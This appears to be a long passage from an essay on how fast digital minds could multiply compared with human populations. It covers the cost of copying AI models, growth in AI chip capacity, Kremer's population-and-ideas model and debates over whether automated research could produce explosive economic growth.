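In their example, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each and low-fertility women have 0.33. About 80% of the high-fertility group's children stay in that group, and 25% of the low-fertility group's children join it. Although family size still runs strongly in families and the high-fertility group has more than enough children to replace itself, the total population in this example shrinks in the long run by about 1.3% a generation.

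The Amish and the Haredim are nowhere near this limit today. If replacement is 2.1 children per woman and women in a community have five on average, the community can lose more than half of its young people and still grow. The other part of the reply, that family size is also falling in high-fertility groups, is more worrying for them. Arenberg and colleagues found falling fertility in all but two of 48 mostly developing countries, which together account for 60% of the world's births. They also divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, education and urban or rural residence, and found fertility falling in every group. In the United States, religious women have more children than others, but completed family size fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The share of Americans who describe themselves as religious also fell,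 from 57% to 43% over roughly three decades.

Haredi fertility is falling too, by about one child per woman in 18 years. Ynetnews' *One in eight Israelis is Haredi; decline in birth rates continues* puts it at 6.1, the lowest in 43 years, rather than 6.5. Regev and Miletzky (2026), in *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025*, attribute the decline to the cost of living, women's move into more demanding jobs and growing attention to their wellbeing. They also count fewer Haredim than Cahaner and Malach do, 1.31 million against 1.45 million, because they identify Haredim differently in government records. If fertility kept falling by one child per woman every 18 years and 13% of children kept leaving, the community would stop replacing itself in about 75 years. The Taub Center's *Israel 2025* (2025) reports falling fertility in every part of Israeli society.

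In *The Insular Fertile Future*, Hanson doubts that high-fertility groups in close contact with the wider culture can keep growing, because so many of their young people leave. He expects the groups that succeed to be both fertile and isolated. But isolation is hard to maintain. Cahaner and Malach find that internet use among Haredi adults in Israel rose from 28% in 2008 to 69% recently. The Amish have kept more distance from modern technology, but they would have to go on doing so while the world around them changed much faster than it does now.

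Even if these groups maintained their birth rates and their children stayed in the group, they would start from a very small base. At 3.1% a year, the Amish would need about 215 years to match the present population of the United States, and nearly 320 to reach eight billion. The Haredim already make up a much larger share of their country's population, but a projection reported by Ynetnews puts them at only 20% to 22% of Israel's population by 2065. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, Hanson himself forecasts an economic decline lasting several centuries, with world population falling before insular groups make it grow again.

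## How fast digital minds can be multiplied

At its recent growth rate, the Amish population doubles about every 22 years. Digital minds need no childhood or schooling, so their owners can double the number at work as soon as they have twice as much hardware. Doubling the hardware has lately taken months. The pace depends on investment in chips and power, and it will probably slow once the industry has no more existing factories to convert.

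### What a copy costs

Training a designed AI or scanning a brain is slow and expensive, but the result is a file that costs almost nothing to copy. For example, anyone can download Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model made up of a trillion numbers called weights. The weights fill 500 gigabytes in the compact format assumed in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection would transfer the file in under seven minutes.

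Running the file takes far more resources than copying it, because each working copy uses chips and electricity for as long as it runs. In Epoch's example, a rack of 72 linked chips loads the weights once and then serves hundreds of users at once. Each user's session needs its own working memory, about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens (word fragments). The number of digital minds at work is therefore the number of sessions the hardware can sustain.

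If F is the cost of training or scanning, N the number of copies and c the cost of hardware and power for each copy, then

cost per copy = F / N + c

Suppose training a model costs $5 billion. (*From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, from Second Thoughts, puts the cost of developing a leading model in the billions.) Spread over a million copies, that is $5,000 each, and over 100 million copies it is $50. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) points out that developers can also compare many systems and copy only the best, whereas a human workforce always includes a wide range of ability.

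A copy starts with all the skills of the original, but it still has to learn about its job, such as who the firm's clients are and how the firm keeps its records. Only one copy has to learn this. Its working memory is also data, so the owner can duplicate it after it has read the files.

### The effective digital workforce

Counting copies says little about how much work they do, because they can run at different speeds and needn't stop in the evening. A better measure is

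effective digital workforce = copies × speed × share of time worked

For example, a million copies that do a job twice as fast as a person would, and work 90% of the 168 hours in a week, would give an effective workforce of 1.8 million. A person on a 40-hour week works 24% of those hours, so the copies would do as much as 7.6 million full-time employees. This assumes that their work is as good as a person's. If a quarter of it were useless, they would replace only 5.7 million.

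An owner can use a given amount of hardware to run more copies or faster ones. Hanson argues that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, up to speeds well beyond a human's, and Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom cite this claim in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). Two minds at normal speed would then cost about the same as one at double speed, because both require the same amount of computation. A brain's parts work in parallel, so a computer with twice as many chips can give each chip half as much of the brain to simulate and finish each step in half the time. Adding chips stops helping when they spend most of their time waiting for messages from one another.

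The same trade-off exists in today's AI, though the limit comes sooner. By Epoch AI's simplified formulas, a rack serving Kimi K2.6 reaches its full output at about 870 users. With 1,740 users, total output is the same and each session runs half as fast, as Hanson's claim implies. Below 870 users, small gains in speed greatly reduce total output, because the chips must reread the weights for each new token, which takes almost as long for a few users as for many. Cutting the number of users from 870 to 435 makes each session only 20% faster and reduces total output by 40%. A single user with the whole rack would get only 1.5 times the speed each user gets with 870.

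Faster digital minds are worth paying for when each step of a job depends on the one before, as in a long proof. More copies would work just as well for answering customers' questions. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, finds that extra agents often help finish a job sooner but do much less to help the group solve harder problems. Doubling the effective workforce may therefore less than double what it achieves, as with people.

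### How fast the hardware is growing

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to an October 2026 analysis by Juniewicz and You in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, it doubles about every nine months, roughly the length of a pregnancy. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report some evidence of a further slowdown since then, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

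This is growth in new capacity, but the number of copies that can work at once depends on all the chips in use. Li's November 2026 analysis for Epoch, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates how many agents all the chips sold to date could serve. (An agent is a session that works through a long task by itself, and inference means running a trained model.) That capacity rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power rose 2.6-fold. Capacity grew faster mainly because Nvidia's newer chips have more and faster memory and better connections to one another, and long tasks depend heavily on both.

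The illustrative doubling times below are calculated from growth rates. The rates for AI hardware are recent trends, while those for people are an observed maximum and a hypothetical maximum.

| What grows | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hutterites around 1950 | 4.15% | 17 years |
| People with 20 surviving children each, at age 25 | 12% | 5.8 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
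| Capacity to run Kimi K2.6 | 3.4-fold | 7 months |
| Capacity to run agents on long tasks | 4.6-fold | 5.5 months |

The 4.6-fold annual growth is unlikely to last. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian summary of Li's analysis, the last change of chip generation brought an unusually large gain. One Nvidia GB300 chip can serve eight times as many agents as the older H200, but Epoch expects its successor to improve on the GB300 only 2.2-fold. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier. Because the total stock grew faster than that, its growth must slow unless sales growth speeds up again.

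Much of the growth in raw computing power comes from buyers spending more, because chips are not getting cheaper fast enough to explain it. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 gives about 37 times as much computing per dollar, after inflation, as a leading chip from 2016. That is a continuous growth rate of about 40% a year over nine years. Computing power that grows 2.5-fold a year has a continuous growth rate of 92%, so if the long-run trend in prices still holds, rising spending accounts for more than half of the growth. Spending on chips can outgrow the economy for a few years, but not indefinitely.

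Better software lets the same chips run more copies. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Owners have often used the savings to run more capable models instead of more copies of the old ones.

### Why capacity is not a headcount

The number of digital workers the world could run equals its total computing power divided by the amount each worker needs, but nobody knows that amount well, and it varies with the model and the job. Epoch estimates that the Blackwell chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second from Kimi K2.6 if each request contained 8,000 tokens. With 128,000 tokens per request, as in some long programming tasks, they could produce only 500 million. A digital worker that has to keep track of a large project therefore needs far more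 hardware than one that answers short questions.

The choice of model matters just as much. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that chips made from 2025 to 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models. Running day and night, these agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion employees. These figures measure only hours worked, and an agent might finish a person's day of work in minutes or spend a day on work that someone then has to redo.

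Erdil and Besiroglu instead start from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 FLOP/s (operations a second), and they assume that software could be equally efficient. At 2023 prices, that gives about $15,000 per worker. The calculation spreads the price of a chip and its electricity over three years of use, so the $15,000 is best read as a yearly cost. They also assume that an H100, Nvidia's leading chip at the time, can perform about 4,000 trillion operations a second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives 1,979 trillion, which would raise the cost to about $25,000.

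The estimate for the brain is much less certain than the price of chips. Erdil and Besiroglu give 10^16 as a higher estimate, which would make each worker cost ten times as much. They conclude that explosive growth would then look unlikely at the prices of the time.

According to Epoch AI, a data centre that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips and cost $35 billion. Suppose it achieves 40% of its maximum speed and runs only digital workers. If each worker needs 10^15 operations a second, the site could support about 550,000 of them, at a construction cost of a little over $60,000 each. If each needs 10^16, it could support only 55,000, at more than $600,000 each.

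If hardware kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would grow tenfold in about two and a half years. So if the estimate of computation per worker were off by a factor of ten, a given workforce would arrive only about two and a half years earlier or later. The error would matter much more if hardware growth stalled before that workforce was reached.

Equal computation doesn't guarantee equal ability. Today's systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so they can take over individual tasks more easily than whole jobs. Developers also use much of their hardware to train new models, which leaves less for running copies.

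### Chips, power and robots

Companies can buy chips only as fast as factories make them. In 2025 the scarcest inputs were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, according to a March 2026 analysis by Somala at Epoch AI. Li and Bye base their forecast on planned shipments of this memory and warn that delays in building data centres could leave finished chips idle.

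Growth has been so fast partly because the industry could convert existing capacity to AI chips. Second Thoughts points out that before ChatGPT, manufacturers made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and that chip factories can switch easily between designs. But existing capacity can be converted only once. For example, if AI chips used 10% of the world's suitable factory capacity, growth of 2.5-fold a year would fill the rest in about two and a half years. After that, growth would depend on better chips and new factories, which take years to build and equip.

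Power could become scarce at about the same time. The world's AI chips draw tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If the total were 30 gigawatts and doubled every year, it would reach 480 in four years, roughly the average electricity use of the whole United States. More efficient chips would slow that increase, but owners would still need new power stations and grid connections, and both often take longer to build than a data centre. (How much energy the planet could supply is a separate limit.)

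Money may run short before either. Epoch calculated in June 2026 that capital spending by five of the largest technology companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or spend savings. Investors will supply the money if they expect the copies to earn enough. This limit therefore depends on demand for digital work, which Li and Bye consider the main uncertainty.

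Digital minds also need robots to take over physical work. Erdil and Besiroglu leave robots out of their cost per worker, but they quote a price of around $100,000 for an advanced industrial robot such as a welder. At that price, the robot would cost more than the computing hardware in the cheaper version of the New Carlisle illustration. Industrial robots also do a narrow range of work. Until factories can make large numbers of more versatile robots, digital minds could direct human workers, but the supply of human labour would then limit the growth of construction and manufacturing, the industries that would have to supply the new chips and power stations.

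### Steps that take calendar time

More workers cannot speed up every step. Concrete has to cure, and a silicon wafer spends months in a chip factory. A million digital engineers could design a better factory in a day and still wait years for it to open. They might find ways to shorten the wait, but they would have to test each new method, and some tests also take time.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman answers doubts about very short doubling times partly with his octopus example, which shows that the laws of physics allow complicated things to grow rapidly. The example is weaker evidence about factories. An octopus egg contains everything needed to grow another octopus from food, while a chip factory depends on thousands of specialised suppliers, and no industrial system can yet reproduce itself without people.

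Shulman also argues from payback times, meaning how long machines and solar panels take to produce as much value or energy as went into making them. If these times are short, reinvestment can make the stock grow quickly. In a sunny place, a solar panel generates the energy used to make it in about a year. If a $100,000 robot could do work worth $20 an hour around the clock, for example, it would earn back its price in about seven months.

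Both examples make growth look easier than it would be. A solar panel generates as much energy as it took to make, but making another one also takes factories, refined silicon and workers, and installing it takes land. The robot's payback is calculated at today's price for its work, which would fall as robots became common. The robot would also need repairs and electricity.

Payback times also leave out the delay before new equipment starts work. Suppose equipment takes P years to produce enough to pay for a duplicate of itself, and each duplicate starts work D years after the order. If owners reinvest everything and nothing wears out, the growth rate r satisfies

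r = (1/P) × e^(−rD)

The last factor has the same form as the discount for later births in the Euler–Lotka equation, because slow construction holds back growth just as late motherhood does. The illustrative growth rates are:

| Payback time (P) | No delay | D = 1 year | D = 2 years | D = 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 200% | 85% | 60% | 40% |
| 1 year | 100% | 57% | 43% | 30% |
| 3 years | 33% | 26% | 22% | 17% |

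With a one-year payback time and no delay, the stock would double in just over eight months. With a four-year delay, doubling would take 2.3 years, and halving the payback time would shorten that only to 1.7 years. If people consumed half of the output instead of reinvesting it, the payback time would effectively double. Even in the slowest case in the table, the stock grows faster than a population would if people had 20 children each, though less reinvestment or a longer payback time could reverse that.

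The formula treats the equipment as a single kind of machine. In practice, a shortage of one essential part, such as memory in 2025, can hold back everything else until producers expand its supply or engineers find a substitute. Shulman's argument therefore gives better support for the claim that the economy could eventually double every year or two than for the claim that it would do so soon after the first capable digital minds appear.

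### What differs for emulations

Emulations would face the same limits on chips, power and construction, but making the originals would be much harder. The cost of mapping a human brain, now trillions of dollars, would have to fall a long way before anyone could scan many people, so the first emulations might all come from a handful of volunteers.

Copies of a few people could fill all the available hardware. If only one scanned person in a thousand were willing and able to work as an emulation, that person's copies could take every job that suited them. The workforce would then have a narrow range of skills and, probably, the same blind spots. A copied lawyer might need a five-year course to become an engineer, but at ten times normal speed the course would take six months, and copies made from it afterwards could start as engineers.

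Emulations would also gain less from better software. Engineers can redesign an AI system to do the same work with less computation, which is one reason the cost of a given level of performance has fallen so fast. An emulation has to reproduce a particular brain, and nobody could safely simplify it without understanding how that brain thinks. Faster and cheaper chips would help both kinds of digital mind.

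An emulation might not work around the clock, because it would get tired and want time to itself. Its owner could save its state on a good morning and start each new copy from that state. But after a day's work, someone would have to let the copy rest, pause it indefinitely or delete it, and many people would regard deletion as killing.

Consent therefore matters more for emulations than for today's designed AI. A volunteer might agree to the scan but not to a thousand copies, and each copy might later change its mind. A law requiring each emulation's consent before it was copied would have little effect on the total unless almost all of them refused, because those who agreed could multiply as fast as the hardware allowed. A legal limit on copies per person would slow growth much more, because each further increase would require new volunteers and new scans.

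## How more minds speed up the growth of ideas

If extra workers add only labour, they lower output per head. But some of them will do research, and a good idea can make everyone more productive. The size of this effect depends on how fast the number of researchers grows and how fast new ideas get harder to find. Digital researchers could multiply much faster than human ones, and the output from their ideas could pay for hardware to run more of them.

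### Why ideas favour large populations

Most goods are rival, which means that one person's use leaves less for everyone else. Two farmers can't drive the same tractor at once, for example. Ideas are nonrival, so every farmer in the world can use the same method of crop rotation simultaneously. The cost of finding an idea doesn't depend on how many people use it. If a vaccine costs $1 billion to develop, the development cost is $10 per person when spread over 100 million people and $1 per person when spread over a billion. A larger population also contains more people who might find the next idea.

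These gains can outweigh diminishing returns. With the illustrative exponents used earlier (0.6 for labour and 0.3 for capital), doubling both inputs multiplies output by 1.87, so output per head falls by 7%. If the number of researchers doubles too, and technology eventually becomes 26% better as a result, output per head ends up 18% higher instead. (The 26% comes from the formula for ideas below, with d = 3.)

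Large countries are not always richer than small ones, because ideas cross borders. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) gives the example of Belgium, which is rich because it can use technology from all over the world, most of it invented elsewhere. Kremer also considers whether extra people could make everyone so much poorer that total research falls. If land accounts for a third of output, this happens only if each person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income.

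### Kremer's model of world population

Kremer combines the effect of people on ideas with Malthusian dynamics, in which population grows whenever income is above a certain level and shrinks whenever it is below. With a fixed amount of land, output is A × p^α, where p is population, so income per head is A / p^(1−α). Better technology raises income for a while, but population then grows until income has fallen back to its old level. In the long run, therefore,

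growth of p = growth of A / (1 − α)

Kremer also assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Technology then grows in proportion to population:

growth of A = g × p

where g measures how inventive each person is. Together the two equations give

growth of p = g × p / (1 − α)

When the population doubles, its percentage growth rate doubles too. Each doubling therefore takes half as long as the one before, instead of the same time as in exponential growth.

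Ashraf and Galor found support for the Malthusian half of the model. Between the years 1 and 1500, better technology and more productive land led to denser populations but had no significant effect on living standards.

Kremer's main evidence for the model as a whole is a series of world population estimates going back a million years. By these estimates, population grew by less than 0.001% a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, about 0.04% a year from then until the year 1, and 0.07% a year from the year 1 to 1600. By the 1960s it was growing by 2% a year. Kremer fitted a straight line to the data and found that each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual growth. The line passes almost exactly through zero, as the model predicts.

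He also compared regions that lost contact with one another when the ice sheets melted and the sea covered the land bridges, around 10,000 BC. If larger populations have more ideas, the largest regions should have advanced furthest by 1500, when European voyages restored contact. They did:

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
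| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.001 | 0 |

The level of technology followed the same order. The Tasmanians had even lost the ability to make bone tools, and the last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to population, the chance of all five regions falling in this order would be 1 in 120. This suggests a link, but five regions are a small sample, and they differed in climate, crops and animals as well as in size.

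The straight line stopped fitting in the late twentieth century. At today's population of just over eight billion, it implies growth of more than 4% a year, about the biological ceiling, but actual growth is below 1%. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot extrapolated a similar trend and concluded, presumably in jest, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Kremer's fuller model avoids this result by letting population respond to income with a delay. As technology speeds up, population cannot keep up, so incomes rise. Once people are rich enough to want fewer children, population growth falls.

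### How much the population data can bear

For 10,000 BC to 1900, Kremer took his world population figures from an atlas by McEvedy and Jones, who had no counts for dates as early as 5000 BC and often had to guess how many people an economy could feed. For dates before 10,000 BC, he used three estimates by Deevey. Hanson (2000) points out that Deevey cited no sources for them and never published them in a peer-reviewed journal.

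Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) examines these data and more recent archaeological evidence, and finds very little support for the claim that growth accelerated steadily from the first farmers until the twentieth century. As far as Garfinkel can tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC trace back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. He thinks a single jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well.

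The early acceleration in population growth depends heavily on the estimate for the year 1. Kremer's table lists 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, which implies that growth rose from about 0.04% a year before the year 1 to about 0.06% after it. If the true figure for the year 1 was 255 million, however, growth slowed slightly, from 0.042% to 0.034% a year.

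Kremer argues that random errors would make his result harder to find, because an estimate that is too low at one date makes the growth that follows look too fast. He adds that McEvedy and Jones had a different theory, in which population jumped after a major invention and then levelled off. A commenter on Garfinkel's essay accepts that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are unreliable, but argues that dropping them removes only one piece of evidence. The commenter points out that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better, and that a model of continuous acceleration needs fewer assumptions than one with separate jumps.

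The history is therefore good evidence that growth can speed up greatly, but weak evidence that it sped up in proportion to population. Modern data are stronger evidence for a link between researchers and ideas.

### Ideas that get harder to find

The growth rate of technology has not risen nearly as much since 1950 as Kremer's simple model implies. World population has more than tripled over that period, so in the model the growth rate should have more than tripled too. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, reports that output per head in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2% a year since 1900, although the number of researchers has grown exponentially for the past 80 years.

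Semi-endogenous growth models explain this by assuming that ideas get harder to find. The economist Charles Jones proposed an equation that Kremer also analyses, and a simple version of it is

growth of A = c × R / A^d

where R is the number of researchers, c is a constant and d measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If d is 3, each doubling of A makes the next 1% improvement eight times as hard, so it takes eight times as many researchers to keep up the same pace. Growth is steady only if A^d grows as fast as R. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, this means

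growth of A = n / d

Lasting growth in ideas thus needs lasting growth in the number of researchers. With d = 3, the formula gives these illustrative results:

| Growth in researchers (n) | Possible source | Growth of ideas (n/d) | Time for technology to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% a year | Moderate population growth | 0.5% | 139 years |
| 4% a year | Births at the biological ceiling | 1.3% | 52 years |
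| 80% a year | Copies of digital researchers | 27% | 2.6 years |

The number of digital researchers in the last row grows 2.2-fold a year, a little more slowly than the computing power of AI chips has grown recently. The table shows long-run rates, which growth approaches gradually. If ideas are growing at 0.5% a year and n jumps to 4%, growth takes about 32 years to get halfway to its new long-run rate, on top of the decades that children need before they can do research. If n jumps to 80%, getting halfway takes five years.

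The value of d is uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate by Bloom and colleagues for the whole US economy that corresponds to a d of about 3.1. Kremer's own calibration, from 2% growth in technology and 1% growth in population, implies a d of only 0.5. Much of the gap comes from what each counts, since the number of researchers has grown faster than the population. That can't continue indefinitely with human researchers, because eventually everyone able to do research would be doing it. Davidson therefore considers stagnation highly plausible if population growth keeps slowing and AI doesn't fill the gap. (Jones has studied the case in which population shrinks.)

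### Two feedback loops

So far n has been a fixed number. In a feedback loop, growth in output itself raises the number of researchers. Davidson describes two such loops. The first ran through people:

more ideas → more output → more people → more ideas

The demographic transition broke this loop when richer people began to have fewer children, which he dates to about 1880. Ideas still raised output, but higher output no longer led to more people, and growth in the leading economies settled at a roughly constant rate.

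The second loop would run through machines:

more ideas → more output → more hardware → more digital researchers → more ideas

This loop doesn't depend on how many children people want, but it would work only to the extent that digital minds could replace people, both in research and in the production that funds it.

Whether a loop accelerates depends on how much growth each round of growth produces. Suppose output rises by 1%, and the economy uses the increase to get 1% more of every input that can grow with output, including researchers. Let b be the percentage by which those inputs raise output directly. The additional researchers eventually improve technology by 1/d percent, which raises output by the same amount. Growth accelerates if

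b + 1/d > 1

because each round then adds more than the one before. If the sum is below 1, the rounds get smaller and growth fades unless something outside the loop keeps it going. The exponents used earlier, with d = 3, give these illustrative values:

| Economy | Inputs that grow with output | b | b + 1/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the demographic transition | People and capital | 0.9 | 1.23 |
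| Since the transition | Capital | 0.3 | at most 0.63 |
| Digital minds can do all work | Digital workers and capital | 0.9 | 1.23 |

Erdil and Besiroglu derive the same condition for AI. With their estimate of 0.32 for 1/d, growth accelerates if b is above 0.68. Many economists assume that doubling every input doubles output, which would make b equal to 1 if all inputs could grow. Land and other inputs in fixed supply could bring b well below 1, and growth would still accelerate as long as b stayed above 0.68.

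The same test helps explain one of Garfinkel's doubts about Kremer, which is that the model may no longer predict accelerating growth if one of its main parameters comes from recent data. In a farming economy with no capital, where land accounts for a third of output, b is 0.67. With d = 3 the sum is exactly 1, so population grows at a constant rate. It is therefore a close question whether the first loop ever accelerated in this way. The second loop passes the test more easily because machines can offset more of the limits that land once imposed.

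The condition doesn't determine how fast growth would become. Human biology would still limit the loop that runs through births, and the supply of chips and power would limit the one that runs through digital minds.

### When automated research becomes explosive

The single d above applies to all research, but ideas may get harder to find at different rates in software, chip design and medicine, and progress in one field helps the others. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the economy as a network of such fields with two feedback loops. In the technological loop, automation and discoveries in one field make research in other fields more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

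The software and hardware loops can accelerate growth together even if neither is strong enough to do so alone. For example, suppose 1% more research effort eventually makes AI software 0.8% more efficient, so that the same hardware can run 0.8% more digital researchers. These extra researchers improve the software by another 0.64%, and so on. Each round is smaller than the last, so research effort ends up only about 5% higher. But suppose the original 1% also raises output enough to pay for 0.3% more hardware. Each 1% increase in research effort then leads to a further 1.1% increase, and growth accelerates.

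In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and automate 5% of research in every other field. Output then grows toward infinity within six years. No real economy could grow that much, so the useful result is that the simulation produces such rapid growth with so little automation outside software. The timing depends heavily on whether trends measured while people still did most of the research would continue once machines did it.

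Investment in digital workers can produce explosive growth even without new ideas. In another of Erdil and Besiroglu's models, technology stays constant and the economy invests in digital workers and ordinary capital. If each digital worker costs $15,000 to run and is as productive as an average American worker, output grows by more than 30% a year as long as the economy saves at least 20% of it. Many countries already save that much. Their formula gives a required saving rate of 29% at $25,000 per worker, and at $150,000 the economy would have to save all its output.

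### Objections and replies

Some research tasks may still need people. If AI can do 90 weeks of a 100-week project almost instantly, the other ten weeks remain, and the project goes only ten times as fast. If AI can do 99 weeks of it, the project goes a hundred times as fast. Aghion and colleagues, whom Erdil and Besiroglu cite, show that such essential tasks can limit growth even when machines do nearly everything else. This is a strong objection if the share of automated tasks stays fixed, because research then speeds up greatly once instead of accelerating endlessly. The objection is weaker if AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads through the tasks fast enough.

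Experiments also take time, and more researchers can't always shorten them. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that building a second identical factory doubles output, but adding a second team to do the same research produces almost nothing of value. More researchers help only if they can split the work into different useful parts and then combine the results. Trammell argues that standard growth models ignore this limit by assuming that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed, even though no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes.

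He therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, which includes anything that lets more researchers work usefully at once. A good simulator, for example, lets engineers test many changes to a production line at the same time. If this technology improves as fast as the number of researchers grows, the standard results hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If it improves more slowly still, automating research may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

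Digital researchers can copy one another's knowledge, so Trammell expects one large gain in how many can usefully work together. Further gains would require research into how to achieve them. But today's copies tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, though he expects developers to eventually make digital minds more varied. This is the hardest objection to settle because nobody has yet measured how fast the limit on the number of useful researchers rises.

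A third objection, made by the philosopher David Thorstad in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), is that ideas may get harder to find faster than minds multiply. He argues that AI would have to keep improving itself quickly for a long time, although each improvement is likely to be harder than the last. The growth condition already includes rising difficulty, and whether that difficulty is enough to stop acceleration depends on b. If b is 0.9, growth accelerates for any d below 10, but if b is only 0.7, d has to be below 3.3, which is very close to the estimate for the US economy. Anyone who expects land, energy or raw materials to hold back output therefore has good reason to doubt acceleration too.

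Thorstad's objection is stronger against a loop that runs only through software. On a fixed stock of hardware, better software is the only source of extra researchers, so b no longer matters and growth accelerates only if d for software is below 1. Researchers can test this by checking whether the efficiency of AI software has grown faster than the effort spent on improving it. Trammell accepts the test as necessary but not sufficient, because it leaves out limits on parallel work. The value of d may also change over time. Kremer notes that his model does not include an ultimate limit to technology, and near such a limit ideas would get harder to find much faster than before.

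Governments could also restrict AI. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that regulation could prevent explosive growth, but think this would usually take lasting cooperation between countries and control over many separate developers. Any country that held back would give up much output, and falling training costs would make the rules harder to enforce. This is a persuasive case that a permanent worldwide ban would be hard to sustain, but milder rules could still slow growth a lot without a treaty. For instance, if every new power station needed five years of permits, digital researchers could multiply only as fast as the permits allowed.

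Economists who forecast long-run growth have mostly not expected it to become explosive. In a survey that Davidson discusses, every expert thought it 90% likely that output per head would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. The survey showed them growth rates for the twentieth century but did not mention AI or the longer history of accelerating growth. Davidson concludes that explosive growth this century is plausible but far from certain. Erdil and Besiroglu think widespread automation followed by explosive growth is about as likely as not.

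### Output and research in 2026

Output and productivity are still growing at ordinary rates in late 2026. This is evidence that explosive growth has not yet begun, but only weak evidence about whether it will. In the illustration above, where the number of digital researchers multiplies by 2.2 each year, the growth of ideas takes five years to get halfway to its new rate, and new ideas then take time to reach factories and hospitals. The second loop also requires digital minds to replace people in most kinds of work, and today's AI is much better at software than at physical work.

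Early signs should appear in AI research, because the work is mostly done on computers and the companies that do it have the best AI. According to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary by Davidson and the other economists behind the 2026 model, Anthropic and OpenAI have said they plan to use their models to develop the next ones. The companies' reports on how much this speeds up their research are mixed. Observers are also divided, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*. Some see the beginning of the "intelligence explosion" that the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted in the 1960s. Others compare AI tools to spreadsheets or modern programming languages, which made people more productive without starting a feedback loop.

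Both views can fit the same facts. If AI writes nearly all of a laboratory's code but researchers still wait for training runs to finish, each researcher gets much more done while the models improve only a little faster. Research also gets harder over time, and better tools have to offset that before they can raise the pace at all, so AI might be contributing a lot even when progress is steady.

Some people at the leading AI laboratories expect AI research to be fully automated soon. Lermen (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, forecasts a fully automated research system by 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of that year at 60%. Lermen cautions that these forecasts come from commercial laboratories. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas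 and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. They found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading laboratories. Laboratory staff can see unreleased systems, but they also have a stronger motive to believe in them.

Trammell proposes an experiment that could narrow the disagreement. Researchers would give larger and larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how much progress each team made in a fixed time. The results would show how large a team can get before extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination raises that limit.

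## Both routes in one growth model

Copying digital minds could speed up economic growth even if new ideas kept arriving at their usual pace. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson isolates this effect by holding the rate of technical progress fixed and letting investors buy machine workers. The same equation includes human population growth, so it can also be used to calculate how fast births would have to increase the population to match the growth from copying.

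### When machine workers pay

Hanson uses the Cobb–Douglas form from earlier, with computers listed separately:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

M is ordinary computers, which make workers more productive. K is all other capital. It includes education and training, which is one reason Hanson's exponent for labour is only 0.25. L is labour, the sum of humans and machine workers. A machine worker costs as much as an ordinary computer, so its price falls just as fast.

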